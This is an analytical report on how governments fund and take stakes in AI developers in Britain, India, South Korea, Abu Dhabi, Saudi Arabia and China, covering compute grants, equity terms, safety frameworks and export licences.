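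In November the fund invested in another chip designer, Fractile, which raised more than £500 million from the fund and others at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Even a £20 million investment would have bought less than half a per cent of Fractile. A holding of that size gives the state a share of any profit but no control, unless the investment agreement contains special rights. The fund also joined a $70 million funding round for Agon, a company that simulates battlefields to train and test military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*.

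Potential Sciences, which designs medicines with a model based on the laws of physics, received both investment and computing time. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* repeats the company's hope of making some chemical calculations 100 times cheaper. A modest number of GPU-hours could make a real difference to such a project but almost none to a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. The fund's choices therefore look sensible for its budget, even if they do little to reduce Britain's dependence on American general-purpose models.

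### Cosine's sovereign model

The exception is Cosine, a London start-up that makes software for writing and repairing code and calls itself a frontier laboratory. In April the government gave it 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, and the fund got an option to invest in its next funding round, according to IT Brief UK's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026). Cosine is using the time to train a model called Lumen Sovereign.

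Lumen Sovereign is intended for banks, defence companies and public bodies that can't send confidential material to a foreign provider. They could install it on their own machines, including ones with no internet connection. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) announced that 13 institutions would help design it, including BAE Systems, BT, HSBC, Lloyds and the Alan Turing Institute. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, which doesn't normally commit anyone to buy anything. Constantin's *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026) attributes the institutions' interest to a shared worry that they rely on American AI.

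Cosine plans to take an existing mixture-of-experts design and "upcycle" it to a larger size. Engineers usually do this by copying parts of a trained model to create additional experts, then training the model further so that the copies specialise. The new model keeps what the old one learned, which avoids most of the computing needed to start again. Cosine plans to spend about a third of its computing time on software engineering and the rest on work such as security testing, checks on bank customers and coordinating clinical trials.

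The budget makes the shortcut understandable. Half a million GPU-hours is a twelfth of what the main Apertus run took, on the same kind of Nvidia processor. At the same efficiency it would provide

500,000 ÷ 6,000,000 × 6.74 × 10²⁴ ≈ 5.6 × 10²³ operations

This much computing time could turn a good existing model into a better coding model, but it is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch. Whether the result can fairly be called "frontier" will therefore depend mainly on the model Cosine started with.

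Cosine has not named that model in its plan. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Lumen Sovereign is not an adaptation of an open-source checkpoint, meaning a published set of weights. This seems to conflict with Cosine's mention of continued training, unless the starting weights are Cosine's own or Cosine is borrowing only the design. If another company trained the original weights, a customer who wants a wholly British system would control the copy on its own machines without knowing what data it was originally trained on.

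Cosine aimed to finish the model in late 2026. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, published in late October, still described it as under development. Cosine's plan includes no promise to publish the weights. The partners, who are the model's future customers, are to help define its security protocols and governance standards. They will therefore have more say in those rules than the public, which paid for the processors.

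### The fund and the AI Security Institute

The British government also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. In the autumn Budget, AISI received another £120 million, and the fund, which takes shares in AI companies, received another £60 million for physical and industrial AI, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the industry's trade association. techUK also lists £80 million for research contracts. Before the Budget, LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* had put the expected figure at £60 million.

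The fund treats safety as a product that a start-up might sell. It lists trust, safety and assurance among its five priority fields, and cites the institute mainly as a reason to build companies in these areas in Britain. It will also pay companies to find better ways of controlling the risks of AI agents.

Companies that receive investment or computing time undergo due diligence, and the fund expects them to obey the law, including copyright law in particular. The published terms do not require them to let the institute test their models, and give the institute no right to see a model before release or to delay its release. An individual agreement could set stricter terms.

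The gap is probably tolerable while awards are this small, because a model made with half a million GPU-hours is unlikely to be more dangerous than the best models anyone can already download. Still, a condition would be easy to impose now, when the companies badly want the hours and have no finished product to protect. If the fund later supports a much larger project, its officials will have a financial reason to want a quick release, while their colleagues at the institute will be looking for reasons to delay it.

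### The managing partner's former firm

A public fund that invests like a venture capitalist needs people with experience in the business, and those people tend to have connections in it. In October 2026 The Citizens, a British campaign group, reported that the former firm of the fund's managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, had put money into two companies that the fund later backed. The overlap does not show that she influenced either award.

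The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) says that she takes no part in decisions that could involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, agreed the arrangements. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 5 June that Ashman was chosen through a five-stage competition with more than 60 candidates, and that ministers had no part in the choice. Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) reproduces his answer.

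There is also disagreement about when the declaration became public. The Citizens claimed that it appeared only in October, while the fund's page is dated May 2026. Neither claim settles the matter, because the date on a web page does not prove when the page went online. The timing also matters for the awards, because the fund had announced its first seven companies in April, before the date on the declaration.

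Some overlap is hard to avoid in a country where a few investors have looked at most of the promising AI start-ups. Recusal is a reasonable remedy, but outsiders cannot verify it unless they know who made each decision. The fund could answer most of the criticism by publishing, with every award, the names of those who decided and those who recused themselves.

### How India subsidises processors

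India's programme is larger and requires more in return. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of over 10,000 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million), part of which subsidises computing for Indian developers. Private companies bid for a place on an approved list and offer their processors at a discount, so the state does not need to own the machines. The mission then pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for eligible users. The National e-Governance Division set the list to last 36 months, with a possible one-year extension (NeGD 2025).

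A second part supports companies that build foundation models, which are general models that others can build products on. The government opened a call for proposals on 30 January 2025. IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* describes the aim as models trained on Indian data that meet global standards and deal with Indian problems. Start-ups, universities, non-profits and established companies could apply.

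Indian officials assessed proposals every month, on a first-come, first-served basis, until they had enough good ones or six months had passed. This may have favoured companies that had a plan ready when the call opened. According to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*, a successful applicant first receives grants or credits for computing time as it reaches agreed milestones, and may then receive funding in exchange for shares. The milestones let the government stop paying if a project stalls, a risk that a British company no longer faces once it has used its GPU-hours.

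By the end of April 2025, the IndiaAI Mission had received 506 proposals, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*. It had just chosen Sarvam AI, a two-year-old company in Bengaluru, to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for public services. *From Proposals to Products*, by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, counts 20 selected proposals, 12 of them for large models. Three models were publicly available by February 2026.

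### Sarvam's allocation

Sarvam received much more computing than any British start-up can get from the fund. Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* puts its allocation at 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors. In a full year they would provide

4,096 processors × 8,760 hours ≈ 35.9 million GPU-hours

This is 36 times the British maximum. A training run that used all of this time as efficiently as the Apertus team did would reach about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold for systemic risk but below the American ones. In practice the run would be smaller, because a company loses hours to failures and needs many for experiments.

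The government values its financial and computing support for Sarvam at 246.72 crore rupees (about $27 million at 90 rupees to the dollar), according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). Hindustan Times prices one H100 at up to 3 million rupees, so buying 4,096 of them could cost five times as much as the support. Renting makes sense for a government that does not know which company will still matter in three years.

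In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Their larger purpose became clearer a few months later, when the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan called the restriction a "wake-up call" in an interview reported by Shrivastava in *From sovereign AI to unicorn status*. An Indian ministry that lost access to Anthropic's models could use Sarvam's even if they were less capable, provided they handled Indian languages and worked well enough to keep a service running.

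The state is also Sarvam's customer and partner. The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, is working with the company on voice services and fraud alerts that will run on the authority's own machines. The governments of Odisha and Tamil Nadu are planning data centres with Sarvam. Such contracts give a company experience that its competitors would also value, and they give the officials who chose it for support a reason to want it to succeed.

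### The state's reported shareholding

India expects something in return for its support, although the details are still uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* relays a summer 2026 report by The Economic Times that the government would get 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam. In return for subsidised computing, Sarvam had issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of loan that must later turn into shares instead of being repaid in cash. The conversion was supposed to happen during a funding round of about $300 million, which valued the company at $1.5 billion.

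The reported size of the state's stake is plausible. At that valuation, 1 to 2 per cent is worth $15 million to $30 million, and the full $27 million of support would correspond to 1.8 per cent. But if the state's debentures convert at the price new investors pay, it would get little reward for having helped early. HCLTech, an Indian IT company, paid $150 million for 10.5 per cent, almost exactly the same price per share.

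A stake of this kind would give the government very little power. Debentures carry no votes under Indian company law. Once they become ordinary shares, the government could vote, but HCLTech alone would have several times as many votes. The conversion terms are not public, so the government might also hold a special right, such as a veto over a foreign takeover, which would matter far more than the size of its stake.

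Whether the conversion has happened is unconfirmed. In July, Raj, in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*, still treated the stake as a reported proposal, and Raghavan declined to discuss it with Hindustan Times. The first part of the round had raised $234 million. *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sarvam closed a $75 million extension in August, with Nvidia among the investors. Together the two sums exceed the planned $300 million, so the conversion seems to be due, but this does not prove that the government now owns shares. The extension also made Nvidia, the American company that makes Sarvam's processors, an investor in India's sovereign champion.

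The possibility that the state would take shares should not have surprised applicants, because the call for proposals had already mentioned it, as Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reported. An official told The Economic Times that the state must receive some of the value that its support under the mission helps to create. Kalash considers this principle more important than the size of the stake, because the same reasoning could apply wherever public computing helps to build a private model.

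Indian commentators disagree mostly about the choice of a single company. Amit Ranjan, co-founder of the government's document service DigiLocker, does not object to the shares, since the state already owns parts of start-ups indirectly through a development bank. He thinks Sarvam will have to win users through quality, because few people choose software out of patriotism. Harish Mehta, a founder of the industry association NASSCOM, argues that India has already lost the race in large language models. He says that a model, unlike a road, can lose value when the people who built it move to another employer.

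Mehta's point is a good argument against treating a finished model as infrastructure, but a weaker one against subsidised processors, which another company can rent when Sarvam no longer needs them. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the firm AI & Beyond, draws a similar distinction in Raj's article. He accepts public shareholdings where scarce computing removes much of a company's risk, but wants them to remain exceptions, with most of the money going into shared infrastructure.

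### What India can require of the companies

India has a stronger claim to use the models it funds than Britain has. A mission official told applicants that the government would be free to use funded models for the public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. Sarvam promised permissive open-source licences for its subsidised models, as Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports. Competitors can then build on those models, although they do not get Sarvam's processors or government contacts. Open licensing was part of Sarvam's selected project, and it is unclear whether every other recipient must do the same.

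On safety, officials asked applicants to use representative data, include ways of ensuring fair outcomes, and comply with India's data protection law. These conditions address discrimination and privacy, but they do not require independent testing for dangerous capabilities or give the government power to hold back a release.

A dispute in November 2026 showed another limit of the terms. Sarvam announced a service that runs open-weight models, including several from China, for customers. Critics asked whether a company that had received cheap processors to build Indian models should run a business based on foreign ones. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the question legitimate but blame government policy more than Sarvam. They argue that India has backed selected companies without creating the wider industry those companies need.

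Hosting Chinese models makes commercial sense, since customers want the best model for a task and the revenue comes at once. The original call allowed applicants to build on existing open-source models if they could persuade the mission's experts, so running Chinese models is not an obvious breach unless Sarvam's agreement says otherwise. A government that objects would have to restrict the use of subsidised processors in advance, because a 1 per cent shareholding would not let it do so afterwards.

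### South Korea's contest

South Korea was stricter about borrowed models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The target was 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry offered processors, data and help with hiring, and planned to review the teams about every six months until roughly two remained. The teams therefore keep competing after they are chosen, and a company that falls short of the target can lose its support.

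The first results came on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessment for 35 and user assessment for 25. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, while NC AI was eliminated because of its score. Naver Cloud scored high enough to advance but was disqualified under the rule that teams had to train their models from scratch. Its model used an encoder to convert images into numbers the language model could process, and the encoder's trained weights came from Alibaba's Qwen.

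"From scratch" could mean several things, and the ministry applied it to weights. A team could adopt a known architecture, but had to start with untrained weights and do the training itself. A ban on all borrowing would have excluded almost every team, since nearly all of them use published research and designs. Naver argued that the encoder was a replaceable part and that the core of the model was its own. That is a fair point about immediate dependence, because Alibaba can't take back weights that Naver has already downloaded. But the ministry's rule tests whether a team could build the next version if foreign developers stopped publishing their weights.

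Upstage faced a more serious accusation, that it had derived its whole model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The head of another Korean start-up based the claim on similarities between some of the numbers in the two models. Upstage invited outsiders to examine its training logs and intermediate versions, and the accuser apologised. Models with similar designs can contain similar numbers, but a complete training record is difficult to fake. A government that cares where a model came from should therefore require these records as a condition of support. Britain could apply this rule to Cosine, whose upcycled model would fail the Korean test if somebody else had trained the original weights.

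The teams published the weights of the models they entered, so their competitors, including those outside the contest, also benefit. After the eliminations, the ministry offered one more place. Naver Cloud and NC AI did not try again, and in February 2026 the place went to Motif Technologies, a smaller company, which brought the number of teams to four. The next evaluation was scheduled for summer 2026.

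## Laboratories owned by Gulf states: Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

In Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, the state owns or part-owns the laboratories, funds them, buys their services and writes their rules, often through the same few people. South Korea's science ministry, by contrast, can drop a team from its contest because it owns none of them. The two Gulf governments can spend far more than Britain's fund, but they need the US government's permission to buy the best processors. Their investment funds have also bought shares in the American companies that lead the field.

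### Abu Dhabi's laboratories and its investor

Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Three organisations there train language models, and a fourth invests in models that others train.

The Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models. It is the clearest case of a state laboratory because it belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, which Abu Dhabi founded by law in 2020. Its largest model, Falcon 180B, was released in September 2023 with 180 billion parameters. It was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the figure for Apertus. The institute rented up to 4,096 GPUs at a time from Amazon's cloud and used about 7 million GPU-hours. Later Falcon models have been much smaller. The largest in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

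G42 is a technology company founded in 2018 that builds data centres, sells cloud services and trains models such as the Arabic-language Jais. Its investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund; the American firm Silver Lake; and Microsoft, which paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in 2024 and took a board seat. The size of each investor's stake is not public.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government announced in 2019, makes the K2 models. It released K2 Think with G42 in September 2025. That model builds on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, so it would have failed South Korea's test. The university trained its next large model, K2-V2, from scratch.

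The investment company MGX dates from March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. G42 and MGX are both companies, so neither has a public founding law that sets out its duties.

### One council for policy and investment

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council directs policy for all four. Gulf Today's *UAE President establishes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) dates its founding law to January 2024. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, issued the law as ruler of Abu Dhabi and appointed the members. Abu Dhabi Media Office's official notice, *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, describes the council as responsible for policy on research, infrastructure and investment. The office's later notice, *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence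 and Advanced Technology Council*, also describes it as driving regulation. The council therefore helps regulate an industry in which it also directs public money.

The council began with six members and had eleven after it was expanded twice in 2025. Six of the eleven also held posts at the laboratories, their parent bodies or MGX. The table draws mainly on Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025).

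| Council member | Other posts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (chairman) | National security adviser; chairman of G42 and MGX |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak (secretary general) | Chief executive of Mubadala; vice-chairman of MGX; chairman of MBZUAI's trustees |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of the finance department; board member of MGX; trustee of MBZUAI |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council; chairman of the defence group EDGE |
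| Ahmed Al Kuttab | Chairman of the Department of Government Enablement; board member of the Advanced Technology Research Council |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42; board member of MGX |

Sheikh Tahnoon, the president's brother, also chaired the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the sovereign fund ADQ and International Holding Company, a large conglomerate, when he took the post, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council*.

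This arrangement speeds up decisions, because the people who can grant G42 land, electricity and capital for a data centre already sit on the same council. It also makes it hard to identify anyone who could refuse G42 something its chairman wanted. Humaid Abushibs, one of the council's two newest members, heads the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal auditor. He may bring some financial discipline, but an auditor who has taken part in a decision is poorly placed to criticise it afterwards.

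### G42's safety framework

In Abu Dhabi, the institute and the university release their models' weights, and the university also published the training data and code for K2-V2. The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024) reports that Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, committed to open-source models. The institute, the university and G42 are not listed companies, so they don't owe investors the quarterly accounts that Anthropic now files.

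G42 is the only one of them that has published a safety framework, which it released in February 2025. METR and SaferAI, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, helped draft it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the framework's main provisions.

The framework starts with two capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables a person with only introductory training to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design new weapons that could do much more damage. It crosses the cybersecurity threshold if it automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) mentions autonomous operation as another concern, but G42 lists it and advanced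 manipulation only as possible later additions.

G42 begins testing with public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that is definitively below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If the first tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 runs deeper ones, in which testers use fine-tuning, careful prompting and software tools to bring out the model's full capabilities. They may also test in Arabic or Hindi if the model is meant for those languages.

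The presumption reasonably saves a developer behind the frontier from repeating expensive tests, but it depends on somebody else having tested the comparison model well and on the benchmarks tracking how dangerous a model is. A model specialised in biology could score poorly on general questions and still be useful to someone designing a pathogen. The framework acknowledges that methods for assessing such biological design tools are less developed.

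The results determine which safeguards a model needs, on two scales of four levels.

| Level | Against misuse of a released product | Against theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary measures | Nothing beyond ordinary measures; open release possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably obtain weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
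| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts at theft |
| 4 | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts at misuse | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts at theft |

The two highest levels of protection against theft have almost the same definition, so it is hard to tell what G42 would have to add to move from one to the other. When a model reaches one of the present thresholds, G42 is supposed to write a more advanced threshold that requires the third level. The company will therefore be writing its next rules just when it has a more dangerous model to sell.

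The framework contains firm stopping rules. If G42 cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it cannot reach the required level of security, it must pause further development. If read consistently, the security scale also rules out releasing the weights of any model that requires more than the first level of security.

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. When G42 launched the framework, it named four of its employees to the board, namely chief responsible AI officer Andrew Jackson, head of responsible AI Adele O'Herlihy, head of technology risk Alexander Trafton and general counsel Martin Edelman. The board reviews the company's most capable models, investigates reports of non-compliance and takes serious cases to the Executive Leadership Committee, which approves changes to the framework. The duties that METR quotes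 do not include a veto over releases.

Outside review is annual, but its scope is unclear. In the text that METR reproduces, reviewers assess whether the framework is adequate by industry standards, which they could do without learning whether G42 follows it. G42's launch announcement, however, promised external reviews of compliance, which would require access to test results and internal records.

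Little public evidence shows that anyone has applied the framework to a particular model. Neither G42's pages on it nor METR's comparison mentions one, although K2 Think would have been an obvious candidate. G42 planned to complete the initial set-up within six months and add further safeguards over the next six, so the basic system should have been running by early 2026. It also promised annual transparency reports. No revision of the framework had appeared by December 2025, when METR compared the twelve published frameworks, and G42's page offering the document did not mention a revision in May 2026.

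### The institute's unfulfilled promise

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, calls for each framework to set risk thresholds, explain how the developer will keep risks below them, and commit the developer not to develop or deploy a model if it can't. The UK government named the institute in the opening lines of its announcement to show how widely the pledge had spread.

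G42 met the deadline, but the institute did not. In December 2025, ten months after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the institute among the signatories without a framework. State ownership can't fully explain this, because privately owned Mistral was on the same list.

A developer behind the frontier can say so in its framework and explain when fuller testing would begin, much as G42 did. The institute could do the same, even if it argued that the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and that Falcon no longer qualifies. The omission matters more for the institute than for a company that sells access to its models, because the institute publishes its models' weights.

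The Seoul text has another weakness in the Gulf. It lets developers withhold sensitive information from the public but asks them to share more with trusted actors, including their home governments. Unlike Anthropic, the institute is owned by its home government, so any report to that government goes to its owner.

### HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia has concentrated its effort in one company, HUMAIN, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs. He is also the country's prime minister and chairs HUMAIN's owner, the Public Investment Fund, which is the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund. A dispute between the company, its shareholder and the government would therefore be his to settle. In October 2025 the fund and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, reached an outline agreement for Aramco to take a significant minority stake, which would add a second shareholder but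 not an independent one.

Mint describes HUMAIN's aims as AI infrastructure, cloud computing and large Arabic-language models. Infrastructure is by far the largest of these. HUMAIN has announced plans for about 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, using processors from Nvidia and AMD, and for a 500-megawatt site with xAI, the maker of Grok.

HUMAIN's main language model is ALLaM. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body that also enforces the kingdom's data-protection law, developed the first versions. HUMAIN then took over development and in August 2025 released a 34-billion-parameter version through its HUMAIN Chat app, starting in Saudi Arabia. Many foreign models handle Arabic dialects poorly, which gives ALLaM a chance to attract users. But HUMAIN also agreed to make Grok available across the country, so ALLaM will have to compete for some customers with a model that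 HUMAIN distributes.

HUMAIN did not exist at the time of the Seoul summit, so it made no promise there. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes none from HUMAIN. HUMAIN's most demanding outside obligations probably come from the American government.

### Conditions on American chips

Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to export advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. American officials feared that China would get the chips, or time on them. Under early pressure to choose between the US and China, G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its holdings in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested in it. The deal with Microsoft came with security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

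The first large approvals for Gulf buyers themselves came in November 2025. The department authorised G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that they met strict security and reporting requirements. If each counts as one processor,

35,000 processors × 8,760 hours ≈ 307 million GPU-hours a year

That is about three times what EFAI's founders hope to provide, on newer hardware.

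The exact conditions are not public, but the department's 2024 programme for trusted foreign data centres gives a good idea of what officials want to know. Applicants must identify their current and prospective customers, describe their physical and digital security, report regularly and let American officials inspect the site. G42 has built a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment to meet such demands.

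OpenAI needs no export licence to put chips in a Texas data centre, so in this respect a Gulf laboratory faces a tougher outside check than an American one, from a government that its owner doesn't control. But the licences govern who can use the chips and where they are kept, and would not stop G42 from releasing a model with poor safeguards. The American government also has its own commercial interests, since the Gulf states are large buyers of American chips and have promised large investments in the United States.

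The licences also complicate the economics of sovereign AI. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, class Saudi Arabia and the UAE as state-led cases and model how a government should divide its budget among data, computing, models and local norms. Control over models, M, depends partly on direct spending and partly on data and computing together:

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here x is the money spent on models, a is how productively the country spends it, and D and C measure data and computing capacity from 0 to 1. θ is the strength of the link between D and C. Because the formula multiplies D by C, plentiful data helps little without computing capacity. For example, with θ at 0.5 and D at 0.8, raising C from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the last term from 0.08 to 0.32.

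In the model, a government raises C by spending more, and Singh and Sengupta assume that money constrains the Gulf states less than most. But those states need an American licence to buy the best chips. The American government therefore in effect sets an upper limit on C, and it can raise or lower that limit for reasons unrelated to Saudi or Emirati policy.

### Shares in competing American laboratories

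Gulf funds have bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete with one another and with the Gulf's own laboratories. The table lists the main purchases on public record, including those by Qatar's sovereign fund, which has no comparable laboratory.

| Investor | State | Laboratory | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | October 2024 funding round; October 2025 sale of employees' shares |
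| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | February 2026, as a co-leader of a $30 billion round |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | xAI | December 2024 and January 2026 rounds |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | March 2024, about $500 million of shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | xAI | Early 2026, $3 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic | September 2025 round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | xAI | December 2024 and January 2026 rounds |

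The funds may have sold some of these shares since, and most have not disclosed what percentage they own. HUMAIN's $3 billion investment bought roughly 1.3 per cent of xAI at its reported valuation of about $230 billion. After SpaceX took over xAI, that holding became about a quarter of one per cent of the combined company. Anthropic's listing will make some stakes easier to trace, because Mubadala and the Public Investment Fund report their American listed shares to the SEC every quarter. The first reports to cover Anthropic are due in February 2027.

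The buyers did not announce any board seats with these purchases. CNBC reported that the FTX shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Ordinary votes would give the buyers little influence anyway, because Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

American law gives foreign funds a further reason to stay passive. The federal committee that screens foreign investment can review even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, an observer's place at board meetings, a say in important decisions or access to unpublished technical information. Access to financial information alone does not trigger this kind of review, so a passive investor can still learn a laboratory's spending plans, which would be useful to a competitor.

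### Whether small stakes soften competition

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing companies. If OpenAI cuts its prices and takes customers from Anthropic, an investor that owns only OpenAI shares gains. One that owns both gains on one holding and loses on the other, so it has less reason to want a price war. In a standard model, the managers of laboratory A care about their own profit plus a fraction κ of the profit of rival B:

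κ = Σᵢ γᵢβᵢ(B) / Σᵢ γᵢβᵢ(A)

For each shareholder i of A, γᵢ is its influence over A's managers, and βᵢ(A) and βᵢ(B) are its shares of the two companies' profits. The managers ignore the rival's losses if κ is 0 and behave as if the companies had merged if κ is 1.

If a fund holds 2 per cent of both laboratories and has influence in proportion to its shares, κ depends on who owns the rest of A. If one other investor, with no stake in B, owns the remaining 98 per cent, κ is a negligible 0.0004 or so. If 980 such investors own 0.1 per cent each, κ is about 0.29. In the second case the fund's stake is twenty times larger than any other investor's, so under the model's assumptions managers give its interests correspondingly more weight.

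The best-known evidence comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the data and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares, which the usual measure of common ownership combines with shareholdings. Defenders of small stakes add that a passive investor has no practical way to tell managers to raise prices. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) reply that common owners can weaken competition without instructing managers, by not pushing for pay schemes that reward them for beating their rivals.

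For the laboratories in the table, the sceptics currently have the better case. Founders or a foundation control the votes, so the fund's influence in the formula is close to zero, and so is κ. American antitrust law treats passive stakes similarly. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner doesn't use them to reduce competition, and it separately restricts one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors.

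But the model counts only the influence that comes with shares, and the Gulf funds can also have influence because laboratories may want more of their money later. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured seeking Gulf investment but worried that the prospect of further rounds would give the investors soft power over the company. That influence would be greatest when a laboratory was short of cash. MGX is also a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and G42 is building a Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. A laboratory that quarrelled with its Emirati shareholder could therefore put both its computing and its next funding round at risk.

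## State investment in Chinese laboratories

China's national AI fund buys small stakes in Chinese companies, whereas the Gulf states own laboratories at home and buy small stakes in American ones. In 2026 the Chinese fund invested in three companies: DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory whose cheap models became famous in early 2025; Moonshot AI, the Beijing maker of the Kimi models; and Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video platform Kuaishou. The sizes of two of these stakes are known, and neither is much above 1 per cent. The Chinese state has stronger ways of directing AI companies, most of which would work just as well without shares.

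### The fund and its money

China's industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI infrastructure and advanced technology (Ma and Tan, 2025). Nearly all of the money comes from the third national chip fund, which zhangxinyue (2025) identifies as the sole limited partner, an investor that supplies capital but does not manage it. The chip fund has 344 billion yuan from 19 state shareholders. The finance ministry holds the largest stake (Fortune, 2024), and state banks and local governments' investment firms hold much of the rest.

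Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai, manages the AI fund. Since the money comes from a programme to make China self-sufficient in chips, the fund has a reason to favour laboratories that use Chinese processors. But DeepSeek's V4 already ran on Huawei chips when it came out in April 2026, before the fund invested.

The Star (2025) reported that the fund would support early-stage projects. DeepSeek was worth about $50 billion when the fund first invested in it, so the managers evidently interpreted the mandate broadly.

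### The purchases of 2026

| Company | Date | Amount paid | Share acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, first round | June | About 980 million yuan | 0.28% |
| Moonshot AI | July | Not public | Not public |
| Kling | August | 1.4 billion yuan | About 1.14% |
| DeepSeek, second round | October | 1 billion yuan | About 0.16% |

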